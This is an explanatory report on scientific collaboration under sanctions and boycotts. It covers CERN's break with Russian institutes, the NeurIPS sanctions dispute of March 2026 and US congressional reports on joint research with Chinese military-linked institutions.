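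About 500 scientists were at risk of losing access to CERN. CERN estimated that around 90 moved to other laboratories and could continue (The Moscow Times, 2024). Physics Today reports that CERN staff had spent two and a half years helping colleagues find new employers. They gave priority to people who could not safely return to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against the government, and to people the experiments could not easily replace. Those who went back to Russian institutes would stay on author lists for a year, and about 100 doctoral students could use CERN data for another year to finish their theses.

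CERN treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) differently, although it is in Dubna, a little over 100 km north of Moscow. JINR opened in 1956 as the socialist countries' counterpart to CERN and has 16 member countries. It is legally an intergovernmental organisation with its own CERN agreement, so the end of CERN's agreement with Russia did not affect it. The JINR agreement was due to renew automatically for five years in January 2025 unless either side gave six months' notice, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022).

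In June 2024, a proposal to exclude JINR failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in CERN's council. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion, but many countries abstained. The abstentions probably saved the agreement. A Hungarian council member said the decision was not political and continued a research collaboration that worked well.

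JINR's legal status seems to have mattered more than who runs it. CERN's council acknowledged in 2022 that the Russian government provided most of the institute's money, and public records put the Russian share of its staff at 93%. Yet physicists at JINR, in Dubna, kept the access to CERN that physicists doing similar work at a Moscow institute lost. JINR cannot start new joint projects with CERN, however, and only scientists who were already involved may take part. CERN's spokesman called the remaining relations symbolic.

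### Joint papers before and after 2022

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) has the most detailed figures. Ding used the OpenAlex database to trace 1.5 million publications linked to Russian institutions from 2000 to 2023. Ding counted a paper once for each foreign country involved, however many authors that country had, and left out papers with more than 100 authors. The figures below are for scholars who had published only from Russian institutions since 2014.

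| Partner region | Share of foreign ties, 2013 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and Northern Europe | 40.7% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| East and South-East Asia, mainly China | 5.5% | not given | 12.6% |
| West and Central Asia | 2.4% | not given | 6.6% |

The move away from Europe therefore began long before 2022, but it sped up from about 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points a year. Three in ten of these scholars' foreign ties were still with Western and Northern Europe in 2023. These figures are shares, so they do not measure how far the number of joint papers fell. Ding also excluded from this group anyone who had published from a foreign institution since 2014, and these may be the Russians with the closest Western contacts. Ding warns against treating the results as proof that the war caused the change.

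*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) covers nine of the EU's older members. Their estimated rate of collaboration with Russia hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, especially on papers involving only two countries. On papers involving several countries, the rate fell from 16.9% to 14.8% in physics and astronomy but rose from 4.2% to 4.7% in medicine. The margins of error are wide because the countries differ so much.

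Part of the fall in physics may reflect a change in labelling at CERN, depending on how the study treated papers with very long author lists. In spring 2023, CERN's experimental teams stopped naming Russian institutes in their author lists. A database that works out an author's country from the institute would miss the physicists at those institutes, many of whom were still working on the experiments.

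*Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) covers more countries and a longer period, from 2013 to 2024. It compares actual collaboration with the level expected from how much each country publishes. In OpenAlex, two-country work between Russia and the older EU members was below the expected level and falling. Two-country work with members that joined from 2004 onwards rose to about twice the expected level, and this continued after 2022. This is surprising because these members include Poland and the Baltic states, which have been among Russia's harshest critics. Work involving several countries declined relative to expectations in both OpenAlex and Scopus, a commercial database, but was still above the expected level in 2024.

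These results can be reconciled. Ding found over 60,000 fewer active scholars in Russia in 2023 than in 2021. If Russians publish less with everyone, their joint papers with Germans can become much rarer while the relative measure stays flat. None of the three studies supports the idea that cutting formal ties quickly ended co-authorship.

### Why contacts outlast agreements

The simplest reason joint papers still appear after formal ties are cut is delay. The research may take several years, and the finished study can take another year or longer to pass peer review and appear in a database. Two groups that began measuring in 2020 and had their data by February 2022 might publish in 2024. Virginia Tech gave much the same explanation for its recent joint papers with Shandong University.

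Partners also keep the data and knowledge they gained before a contract ended. Both groups may hold copies of the same dataset and know which instrument gives unreliable readings in winter and whose calculations need checking. A German scientist who needs to understand an odd result from 2021 will probably still write to the Russian who recorded it, because nobody else can explain it.

Some scientists keep their contacts by changing employer, as the 90 physicists at CERN did. Ding counted over 5,500 scholars who left Russia and published from abroad in 2023. Such moves can make international collaboration look healthier than it is. Suppose a physicist moves from Novosibirsk to Hamburg and writes a paper with her old office neighbour. Databases will record it as a German-Russian collaboration, though a year earlier a paper by the same two people would have been purely Russian.

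Many bans do not apply to individuals. The DFG controlled its grants and the German universities controlled their agreements, but neither had authority over what two professors wrote together in their own time. Such contacts are also possible between the United States and China, because most of the American restrictions concern federal money and listed institutions.

### What the contacts lose

Scientists who continue without an agreement usually have to work without money. The German groups kept their own funding, but the DFG stopped paying Russian partners in projects where it had funded both sides. That may not matter much to two mathematicians who can work by email, but an experiment that needs fresh samples every month can't continue that way.

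Equipment is a problem for both sides. Russian physicists lost access to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator, which has no equivalent in Russia. CERN and its partners had to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, and 50 million francs' worth of planned equipment and other help for upgrades, according to Physics Today. Scientists on ATLAS, one of the main detectors, also had to transfer their Russian colleagues' tasks and know-how to other institutions.

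Losing students may do the most lasting damage. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, told Physics Today that a joint CERN-JINR summer school had inspired him as a student. He expects young Russian physicists to look to China and other Asian countries instead, or to use their skills for the Russian military. The Russian Academy of Sciences planned to start a job programme in 2026 for physicists returning from CERN. According to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026), the academy's president said many had already come back but gave no figure.

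An agreement also gives scientists legal cover. It typically settles who owns the results, who may see the data and which office is responsible if something goes wrong. Without an agreement, a professor may have to judge alone whether sending a file breaks a sanction, and many will decide not to risk it. Joint American and Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019, according to an analysis by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, reported in The Wire China. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told the same outlet that people now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Such talks are generally legal, so this chilling effect can reduce individual contact even where nobody has banned it.

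Old contacts are hard to replace. Scientists tend to meet new partners through conferences, visits and students, and institutions ended these first. A group that keeps its partners but finds no new ones will shrink whenever someone retires or changes subject. Moving abroad does not fully solve this. Ding found that in most of the countries where Russian scholars settled, they became less likely to be first or last author, the positions that usually go to the people who led the work. Sanctions or a lack of support may explain this, but newcomers to a team also often start in the middle of the author list.

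### A working channel or the tail of earlier work

Governments might want scientists to stay in touch so that they can warn each other of dangers or rebuild cooperation later. But joint papers are poor evidence that scientists are still in touch, because the papers may be the last results of projects that ended long ago.

New joint work could have fallen sharply after February 2022 even though the European figures for 2021 to 2024 are stable, because papers appear long after projects begin. If every joint project took exactly three years from first idea to published paper, and scientists started no new ones after February 2022, joint papers would keep appearing at the full rate until early 2025 and then stop. Real projects vary in length, so the decline would be gradual. Ding's data end in 2023, a year before the European figures.

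Better data could tell the two apart.

| What to look at | If only old work remains | If scientists are still starting new work |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of authors publishing together for the first time | Hardly any, and fewer each year | A steady number |
| When the authors gathered their data | Almost always before 2022 | Often after 2022 |
| Grants named in the paper | Awarded before 2022 | New grants, or none |
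| Students among the authors | Mostly people who have since graduated | New names each year |
| Subject | The old project's question | New questions |

Researchers would also need a comparison, because partners go on publishing for a while after an ordinary grant runs out. Continued publication alone therefore does not show that a working relationship has survived. If German and Russian co-authors kept publishing for longer after 2022 than German and French co-authors do after a grant expires, that would suggest they had started new work. A study of papers would still miss calls, drafts and private advice. Researchers could ask about these in a survey, but Russian scientists might reasonably be afraid to answer.

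Russia was the leading foreign partner of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences until 2022, when it began to fall to ninth place, according to research by Myroslava Hladchenko that Ding cites. Publication delays can't explain the eight years between Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the start of that fall, so the academy's scientists must have started a good deal of joint work with Russians after the annexation. But many formal ties may also have survived those years, so this is better evidence that working relations can outlast a political break than that they can continue without institutions.

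What happens to working relations with Russian scientists probably depends on the field and the rules. JINR's access to CERN will fade unless CERN changes its policy, because no new people may join. A theorist in Berlin and one in Moscow, who need neither a laboratory nor a German funder's permission, could keep working together for decades.

### The boycott after the First World War

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) provides the best measurement of how much a scientific break can harm research. It studies the First World War, which split the leading scientific countries between the Allies and the German-led Central powers. Journals from the other side arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues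 to punish them for supporting the war effort.

Iaria and colleagues compiled censuses of the world's university scientists for 1900 and 1914, and collected papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the opposing wartime camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from their own country. Citations to the other camp's prewar work did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists did not know about the recent work, rather than that they refused to cite it out of spite.

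They then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on domestic research. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on work from the other camp, while American biologists had not. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the most cited 1% of research suffered at least twice as much as those cut off from the top 3%, and the most productive scientists lost far more papers than the rest. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

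The study controls for many effects of the war. Iaria and colleagues used more than 6,500 obituaries to check that the affected scientists had not died in greater numbers, and the results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But the estimates cover the war and the boycott together, so they do not measure the harm from the boycott alone.

The effect of a similar break today would probably be smaller than these figures. A scientist in 1916 might wait years for a German journal, while an AI researcher in Ohio can read a new paper from Beijing the same morning. Iaria and colleagues point out that the difficulty now is finding the important work among millions of papers. A trusted colleague can help with this, so individual contact may still matter even when everything is online.

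During the First World War, the British astronomer Arthur Eddington learned of Einstein's general theory of relativity through Willem de Sitter, a Dutch colleague in a neutral country. In 1919 Eddington helped lead the eclipse expeditions that tested the theory.

### The American suspension of 1980

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration cut back official scientific visits and high-level meetings but did not cancel the agreements behind them. A month later, the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. The US National Academy of Sciences responded by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet academy for six months, but it left individual American scientists to decide whether to continue their exchanges.

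Thousands of scientists had already joined a boycott of the Soviet Union over its imprisonment of the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents. Scientists can therefore choose to end individual contact even while their government permits it.

American scientists who wanted to stay in touch with Soviet colleagues had fewer options than American scientists now have with Russian ones. Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel and often to publish abroad, so contact could rarely continue if officials objected. The suspension did not free Sakharov, who stayed in Gorky until December 1986. It may still have shown Soviet scientists that their American colleagues cared about him, but that is hard to measure.

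### Should a boycott spare individual contacts?

Those who want to protect individual contacts argue that scientists should not be equated with their governments. Many Russian researchers opposed the war, and some took risks to say so. Alt also thought Germany needed to know what Russian academics were thinking, and wanted to be able to restore cooperation later. "Freezing relationships does not mean destroying them," he said. Hannes Jung, a retired particle physicist in Hamburg who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, thinks CERN's link with JINR is a channel worth keeping for the same reason. A researcher in Social Science Space (2022) argues that stopping joint research also slows work on long-term global problems and makes later collaboration less likely.

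Opponents reply that the exceptions undo the boycott. Hryn'ova (2026), a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, makes the most detailed case in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*. She points out that JINR shares the town of Dubna with Raduga, which designs Russian cruise missiles, and that JINR helps train specialists for the town's military companies. In her view, JINR's foreign partnerships give its staff access to advanced technology that can indirectly help the Russian military. Ukraine put JINR under sanctions in August 2025.

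Hryn'ova shows convincingly that JINR is close to the arms industry. She does not show that any particular contact with CERN improved a missile, which would be very hard to prove from the public documents she uses. But contact could plausibly help weapons work through training, since an engineer who learns to build fast electronics for a particle detector can later use the skill elsewhere.

Fusion research raises the same dispute on a larger scale. In September 2026, Russia was still a member of ITER, the experimental reactor under construction in France, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). It supplies parts for the reactor's magnets and vacuum chamber. Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group argues in European Pravda (2026) that ITER has become a sanctions exemption that benefits the aggressor. She does not accept that ITER's legal structure makes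 it impossible to cut ties, because CERN ended its own with Russian state institutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because Russia is a full member of ITER but was only an observer at CERN.

Much of the disagreement is about what a boycott is for. If it is meant to keep useful technology from a military, the subject of the research matters, and a joint paper on the history of mathematics does no harm. If it is meant to condemn a government, ending official ties achieves most of that, and private letters hardly weaken the condemnation. But some supporters want the boycott to hurt scientists so that they or their institutions stop backing the war, and any continued contact reduces that pressure. CERN's council condemned Russian institutes that had publicly endorsed the invasion, though a postdoctoral researcher at one of them may have had no say in the statement.

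Gerson Sher spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states. He told Physics Today that he still believes passionately in cooperation, but that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) should face a boycott if Putin is discussing with its scientists how they can help the war effort. He expects relationships to resume once the war ends. That is less certain if the break lasts until the people who know each other have retired.

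CERN's compromise over JINR suits neither side very well. It keeps the experienced staff, who would know best how to pass on useful technology if Hryn'ova is right about the danger. It also shuts out the students, without whom Jung's channel will eventually close.

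## How do AI conferences treat researchers from sanctioned institutions?

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepts papers from most Chinese institutions under US restrictions, including Huawei. It refuses papers from anyone on the Treasury Department's blocking list, which bars Americans from almost all dealings with the people and organisations it names. In March 2026 NeurIPS seemed to extend that refusal to many more Chinese institutions. Chinese scientific associations called for a boycott, and within four days the organisers apologised and corrected the rule. One association kept its measures against the conference after the apology and seems never to have withdrawn them.

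### Why conferences matter

For an AI researcher, a paper at a leading conference counts for about as much as an article in a top journal for a biologist. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Volunteers judge the submissions. In 2025 they included over 20,000 reviewers and more than 1,600 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis.

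Authors and reviewers can take part without an agreement between their universities. Each registers with a personal profile on the website OpenReview, according to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook. Reviewers do not see the authors' names, so a professor in Ohio may help improve a paper from Beijing without knowing where it came from. The organisers can find out, because each profile must list every current affiliation, even a consulting job that takes up a fifth of someone's time. They use this information to avoid conflicts of interest, but it would also show them who works for a sanctioned company.

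Companies also recruit at conferences. When ICML, another leading AI conference, was held in Seoul in July 2026, large Chinese companies competed for recruits at their stands and on a cruise boat, according to 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击*.

### Which sanctions apply to a conference

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is a non-profit registered in California, so US sanctions bind it even when the conference meets abroad, as it does in Sydney in December 2026. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these sanctions, and much of the trouble in March came from confusion between its lists.

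| List or tool | Department | What it does | Effect on a conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, the blocking list | Treasury | Freezes assets and bars Americans from dealing with those named | No services to anyone on it |
| List of Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | Bars Americans from trading the companies' securities | None on papers |
| Sanctions List Search | Treasury | Searches both lists, and others, at once | None by itself, since a match may be on either list |
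| Entity List | Commerce | Requires a licence for certain exports | Little, because published research and peer review are generally exempt |

Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the second list but not the first, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. An organiser who typed "Huawei" into the search tool would get a match, but it would only mean that Americans may not buy the company's securities. The Section 1286 list, which affects defence funding, does not stop anyone from submitting a paper either, though an American co-author may still have to worry about it.

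### Is peer review a service?

The law behind these sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "informational materials" such as books and papers, which Americans can export to and import from even people under sanctions. The professor in Ohio can therefore download and read a finished paper by someone on the blocking list.

But the exemption covers finished material, not services that help to create it. When a reviewer asks for another experiment and an editor sends the paper back for changes, they help to create the published version, and OFAC could call that a service. No court has ruled directly on the question, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The closest precedent it found is a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service, provided no money changed hands and nobody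 gave technical assistance. Giving a speech, however, requires much less help from the organisers than publishing a reviewed paper.

In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask the government's permission to edit papers from countries under a trade embargo. The reversal allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large US engineering association, to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, The Transmitter reports. Substantial rewriting or co-authorship could still count as a prohibited service, according to a summary published with Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

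That decision was about embargoed countries, whereas the blocking list names particular people and organisations, so the decision may not protect a conference that reviews their papers. It does show that OFAC does not always treat ordinary peer review as a forbidden service. NeurIPS may still be stricter than the law requires, but a foundation run largely by volunteers has little reason to test this in court.

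### The NeurIPS dispute, 23 to 27 March 2026

On Monday 23 March, NeurIPS published the handbook for its 2026 conference. One clause said that US law prohibited providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that NeurIPS was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The clause linked to the Treasury's search tool rather than to the blocking list.

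Based on that link, the rule appeared to exclude dozens of Chinese organisations, including Huawei, SMIC and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. Huawei had previously sponsored the conference, according to Reuters. The rule did not define who "represented" a sanctioned institution, so it was unclear whether it covered a university student who wrote a paper during an internship at Huawei.

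Press reports added to the confusion. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) named Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University as institutions under American sanctions. Both are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which the Treasury's tool does not search, so the clause may never have applied to them. The AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article wrongly put Huawei and SMIC on the blocking list. Reports also differed on whether the policy was new. Caixin described it as the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions, but Eduardo Baptista of Reuters wrote that earlier rules had barred anyone on the blocking list.

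The first organised response came on Wednesday 25 March from the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists. It urged Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and refuse to work for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences. Chinese universities often use this catalogue to judge researchers' work.

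The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott on Thursday, and the China Society of Image and Graphics protested, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The same day, a social media account affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchange".

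Individual researchers also withdrew. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of the Chinese technology company Tencent declined senior roles in the review process, according to Caixin. Outside China, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, also refused and called the policy absurd.

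On Friday 27 March, CAST announced two measures in its *Statement* (2026). It would stop accepting funding applications from scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would spend the money on domestic conferences or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It would also stop counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects.

NeurIPS apologised later the same day. The organisers said they had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than they were required to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. "The responsibility for that error is ours as an organization," they wrote (NeurIPS, 2026).

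The corrected rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only those on the blocking list and anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" them. It expressly admits institutions on the Treasury's other lists. But it does not define affiliation, and it still treats peer review as a service. It also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which raises doubts about how carefully its legal content was checked.

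The original clause refused papers that the law allowed. NeurIPS's explanation is believable, because few organisers would deliberately turn away a former sponsor and many of their own authors. It is less clear whether the boycott forced the correction. The apology came soon after CAST's announcement, but NeurIPS had already posted a first response on Thursday, and researchers in several countries were complaining. Chinese pressure probably made the organisers act faster and may have made the apology more humble.

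### Did the boycott last?

After the apology, CCF accepted the organisers' explanation and dropped its boycott, but CAST, the other main Chinese body, kept its measures, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*. CAST had not changed its position by mid-April, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), and there is no sign that it has since.

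CAST's second measure applies only to its own projects, so universities can still count a NeurIPS paper when they decide on promotions. CAST also promised to recognise the influence of such papers if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated them fairly. Researchers with other funding can still pay for the trip to Sydney.

Some Chinese scientists were still afraid to submit. A former NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to because they worried a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided because his co-authors came from different regions, institutions and companies, which had different priorities. If one author of a joint paper faces a penalty at home, the others may have to publish elsewhere too. Papers were due on 6 May, so researchers had less than six weeks after the apology to decide.

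It is unclear how many papers from China NeurIPS received or accepted in 2026, but Chinese researchers are still taking part in the conference. Yisen Wang of Peking University is one of the tutorial chairs, and someone from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, helps lead the track on evaluations and datasets. The machine-learning researcher Liu Tie-Yan is an invited speaker, the first from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to the Chinese news portal 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). All of them are prominent, however, and doctoral students who need CAST's funding may have stayed away.

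The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is a partial comparison. CCF had downgraded it in its catalogue, but Chinese scholars did not submit fewer papers in 2026, though visa problems kept many of them from attending, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. If NeurIPS is similar, visas may affect attendance more than a Chinese association's official disapproval does. Besides its Sydney meeting, NeurIPS is holding smaller ones in Paris and Atlanta this year, so authors who cannot get a visa for one country have somewhere else to present.

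### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

NeurIPS could have learned from a 2019 dispute over Huawei. In May of that year, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE, which publishes many of the world's engineering journals, then stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. CCF protested and called on its members to withhold their services from IEEE, much as it did with NeurIPS seven years later. IEEE lifted the restriction after the Commerce Department made clear that peer review did not break the export rules.

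IEEE barred Huawei researchers from reviewing papers in 2019 because the Entity List restricts the export of technology, and it was concerned about what a reviewer might learn from an unpublished manuscript. NeurIPS barred them as authors in 2026 over the Treasury's sanctions, which restrict services and so raised concerns about the help authors would receive. Neither law required the ban.

IEEE's solution is more secure than NeurIPS's because the Commerce Department confirmed that the fundamental research exclusion applied. NeurIPS corrected its rule on its own judgement, and OFAC has issued no similar clarification. The rule could change again if the foundation's lawyers become more cautious or OFAC takes a harder line.

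Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. That seems sensible, because even if OFAC refused, researchers would know where they stood and that the limit came from the government, not the conference.

### Why the Chinese associations had influence

NeurIPS needs Chinese researchers. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research centre, tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. They found about 4,100 working in China and about 3,500 in the United States. The United States had been well ahead in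 2022.

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes only 12% to 15% of accepted papers to mainland institutions. That is hard to reconcile with the other counts, which are much higher, and is probably too low. The Carnegie figures are also limited, because Ma and Yang could only track authors who kept detailed online profiles.

Reviewers may matter even more than authors. If fewer people submit, a conference can accept a larger share of the papers or hold a smaller meeting. But if reviewers drop out, everyone else has more work. If each of the 21,500 papers needs four reviews and 20,000 people share the work, each person writes a little over four. If a third of them refused, the rest would have to write more than six each, and many would probably do it badly.

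Chinese researchers have little formal say in how NeurIPS is run. In 2025 its board had no member from a mainland Chinese institution, according to the same blog. A boycott was therefore one of the few ways they could put pressure on the organisers, but those who refused to submit lost a publication themselves.

Smaller groups do not have this kind of influence, and no association of Russian or Iranian scientists could have threatened NeurIPS with the loss of so many authors and reviewers. The corrected rule follows the Treasury's blocking list more closely, but it still bars everyone on it. The list includes 873 Chinese entities, according to Global Times, though most of these are unlikely to write AI papers. The rule probably still excludes students and researchers from Skoltech, the Moscow university that MIT helped to found, because American sanctions put the university on the list in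 2022.

### The case for separate venues

Some Chinese scientists concluded from the dispute that they should rely less on conferences run from America. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote online that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". A scientist who helps to run a Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that, in the weeks after the apology, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of such conferences how they could become more competitive. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, thinks the boycott could signal that China is increasingly able to do advanced AI research on its own.

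Money alone will not give a Chinese conference the standing of NeurIPS. Researchers submit to NeurIPS because the people they want to impress, including Americans and Europeans as well as Chinese, read its papers. A new conference would have to persuade many of them to move at about the same time. Chinese associations can make this easier by changing which papers count towards grants and promotions in China, but they have no such power over researchers abroad. If a Chinese conference succeeded mainly with Chinese authors, Chinese and foreign researchers would become less likely to review and criticise each other's work.

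Existing conferences could try to escape American law instead. Roudi would be happy to see them leave the United States, and so would Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. But holding the meeting abroad is not enough, as the Sydney meeting shows, because the sanctions apply to the foundation wherever the meeting takes place. Moving the foundation to Switzerland or Singapore would solve that problem, but American citizens must obey the sanctions wherever they are, so the conference's American editors and reviewers might still have to refuse a paper from someone on the blocking list.

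## Do the restrictions protect security, and what do they cost research?

American researchers have published thousands of papers with Chinese institutions that have military ties, but there is little public evidence that this work improved a weapon. The few cases that come close to showing this are in materials science and explosives, not AI. The harm to research is easier to measure. After the US government began investigating researchers' links with China in 2018, citations and federal grants fell for American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues, relative to similar scientists who had not. Chinese scientists who had relied on American co-authors also did worse, which supporters of the restrictions may count as a success.

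### Joint papers with military-linked institutions

The best-known count is in *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which Moolenaar chairs. Investigators found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department funding or support and had a Chinese partner. The papers were linked to more than 300 grants. After researching the partners, mostly in Chinese-language sources, the investigators concluded that over 700 of the papers involved China's "defense research and industrial base".

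The committee defines that base broadly. It includes the military, state-owned arms companies, the security services and designated defence laboratories, as well as two groups of universities with military ties and every university that China's defence science agency helps to run. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is one of these, so a paper co-written with any of its departments could count, even if it had nothing to do with weapons.

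*New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), the House Select Committee on China's press release for the same study, reports about 800 defence-linked papers and more than $2.5 billion in funding. The $2.5 billion seems to be the value of the American projects, not money paid to Chinese institutions. A project may produce dozens of papers, only one of which has a Chinese co-author.

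The House Select Committee on China later did the same for the Energy Department, which funds the American nuclear weapons laboratories and a great deal of basic physics. Its report *Containment Breach* counts about 4,350 papers with Chinese partners over the same two years, about 2,200 of them with partners in China's defence base.

These figures show large-scale contact, but not widespread law-breaking. The committee itself complains that the Defense Department allowed its researchers, in many cases, to work with institutions on government restriction lists. Congress banned defence-funded research with Section 1286 institutions only late in the period the committee studied, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, and the committee acknowledges that many of the grants began before that period.

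One of the committee's AI cases is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The authors worked at the University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001 because of its work on rockets and drones. The US Navy funded the research under an award for planning drone swarm missions. The Navy evidently thought the subject had military uses, and Beihang has the expertise to exploit them. But the committee does not show that Beihang learned anything from its co-authors that it could not have learned from the published paper.

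The link to security is weaker for two papers on neural mechanisms by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Peng Cheng Laboratory in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP points out that Peng Cheng runs a cyber range, a simulated network on which people practise attack and defence. That is a good reason to ask what else the laboratory does, but it is little evidence that these papers on the brain pose a security risk.

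### The Zhejiang and Shanghai laboratories

A second study, "Shared Labs, Shared Harm", concerns surveillance more than weapons. The business intelligence firm Strategy Risks published it in December 2025, and it covers two state-backed AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025).

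The Human Rights Foundation, which sponsored the study, lists the American funding in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). SAIRI's papers acknowledged the National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. These numbers are small compared with 3,000 papers, but that total covers both laboratories and partners in every country.

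The laboratories have close ties to the security services. Lu Jun, SAIRI's director since 2020, came from the state electronics company that built the policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab works with six institutes of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The lab was also a formal partner in a $13 million British programme at the University of Bath that worked on recognising people by the way they walk.

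The evidence about particular projects is weaker. The Human Rights Foundation describes AlphaTracker, a program that SAIRI developed with American universities, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". NTD describes it as a tool for analysing animal behaviour. A method that tells animals apart in a crowded cage might help someone track people in a crowd, but they would first have to adapt it, and neither account gives an example of the police doing so.

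According to the study, the danger comes from the laboratories' ties with the security services, "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves". That is a fair argument against working with the laboratories, but partly a moral one. A professor might refuse to work under a director from that company even if she were certain her research would never reach Xinjiang.

### What papers leave out

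The obvious objection to all these counts is that the Chinese military can read a published paper without its authors' help, but they know more than they put in it. A paper on a new way to train a model may omit the twenty versions that failed, and the authors could save a colleague months of work by describing them over lunch. Students who work in a laboratory learn even more.

The committee's best example is from Duke University, where in 2006 an Air Force-funded laboratory built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, suggested working with a laboratory in China, and the Duke faculty agreed. Liu allegedly passed on proprietary research without their knowledge, and Duke lost patents and royalties. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of similar materials for stealth, probably for the J-20 fighter.

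The House Select Committee on the CCP also obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution. The professor had worked on Defense Department-funded research for more than a decade. According to the documents, the partnership helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". This is some of the strongest evidence that China's military benefited, because it comes from the Chinese side. The writers may have exaggerated, though, since an academy has an interest in making its projects sound important to the state.

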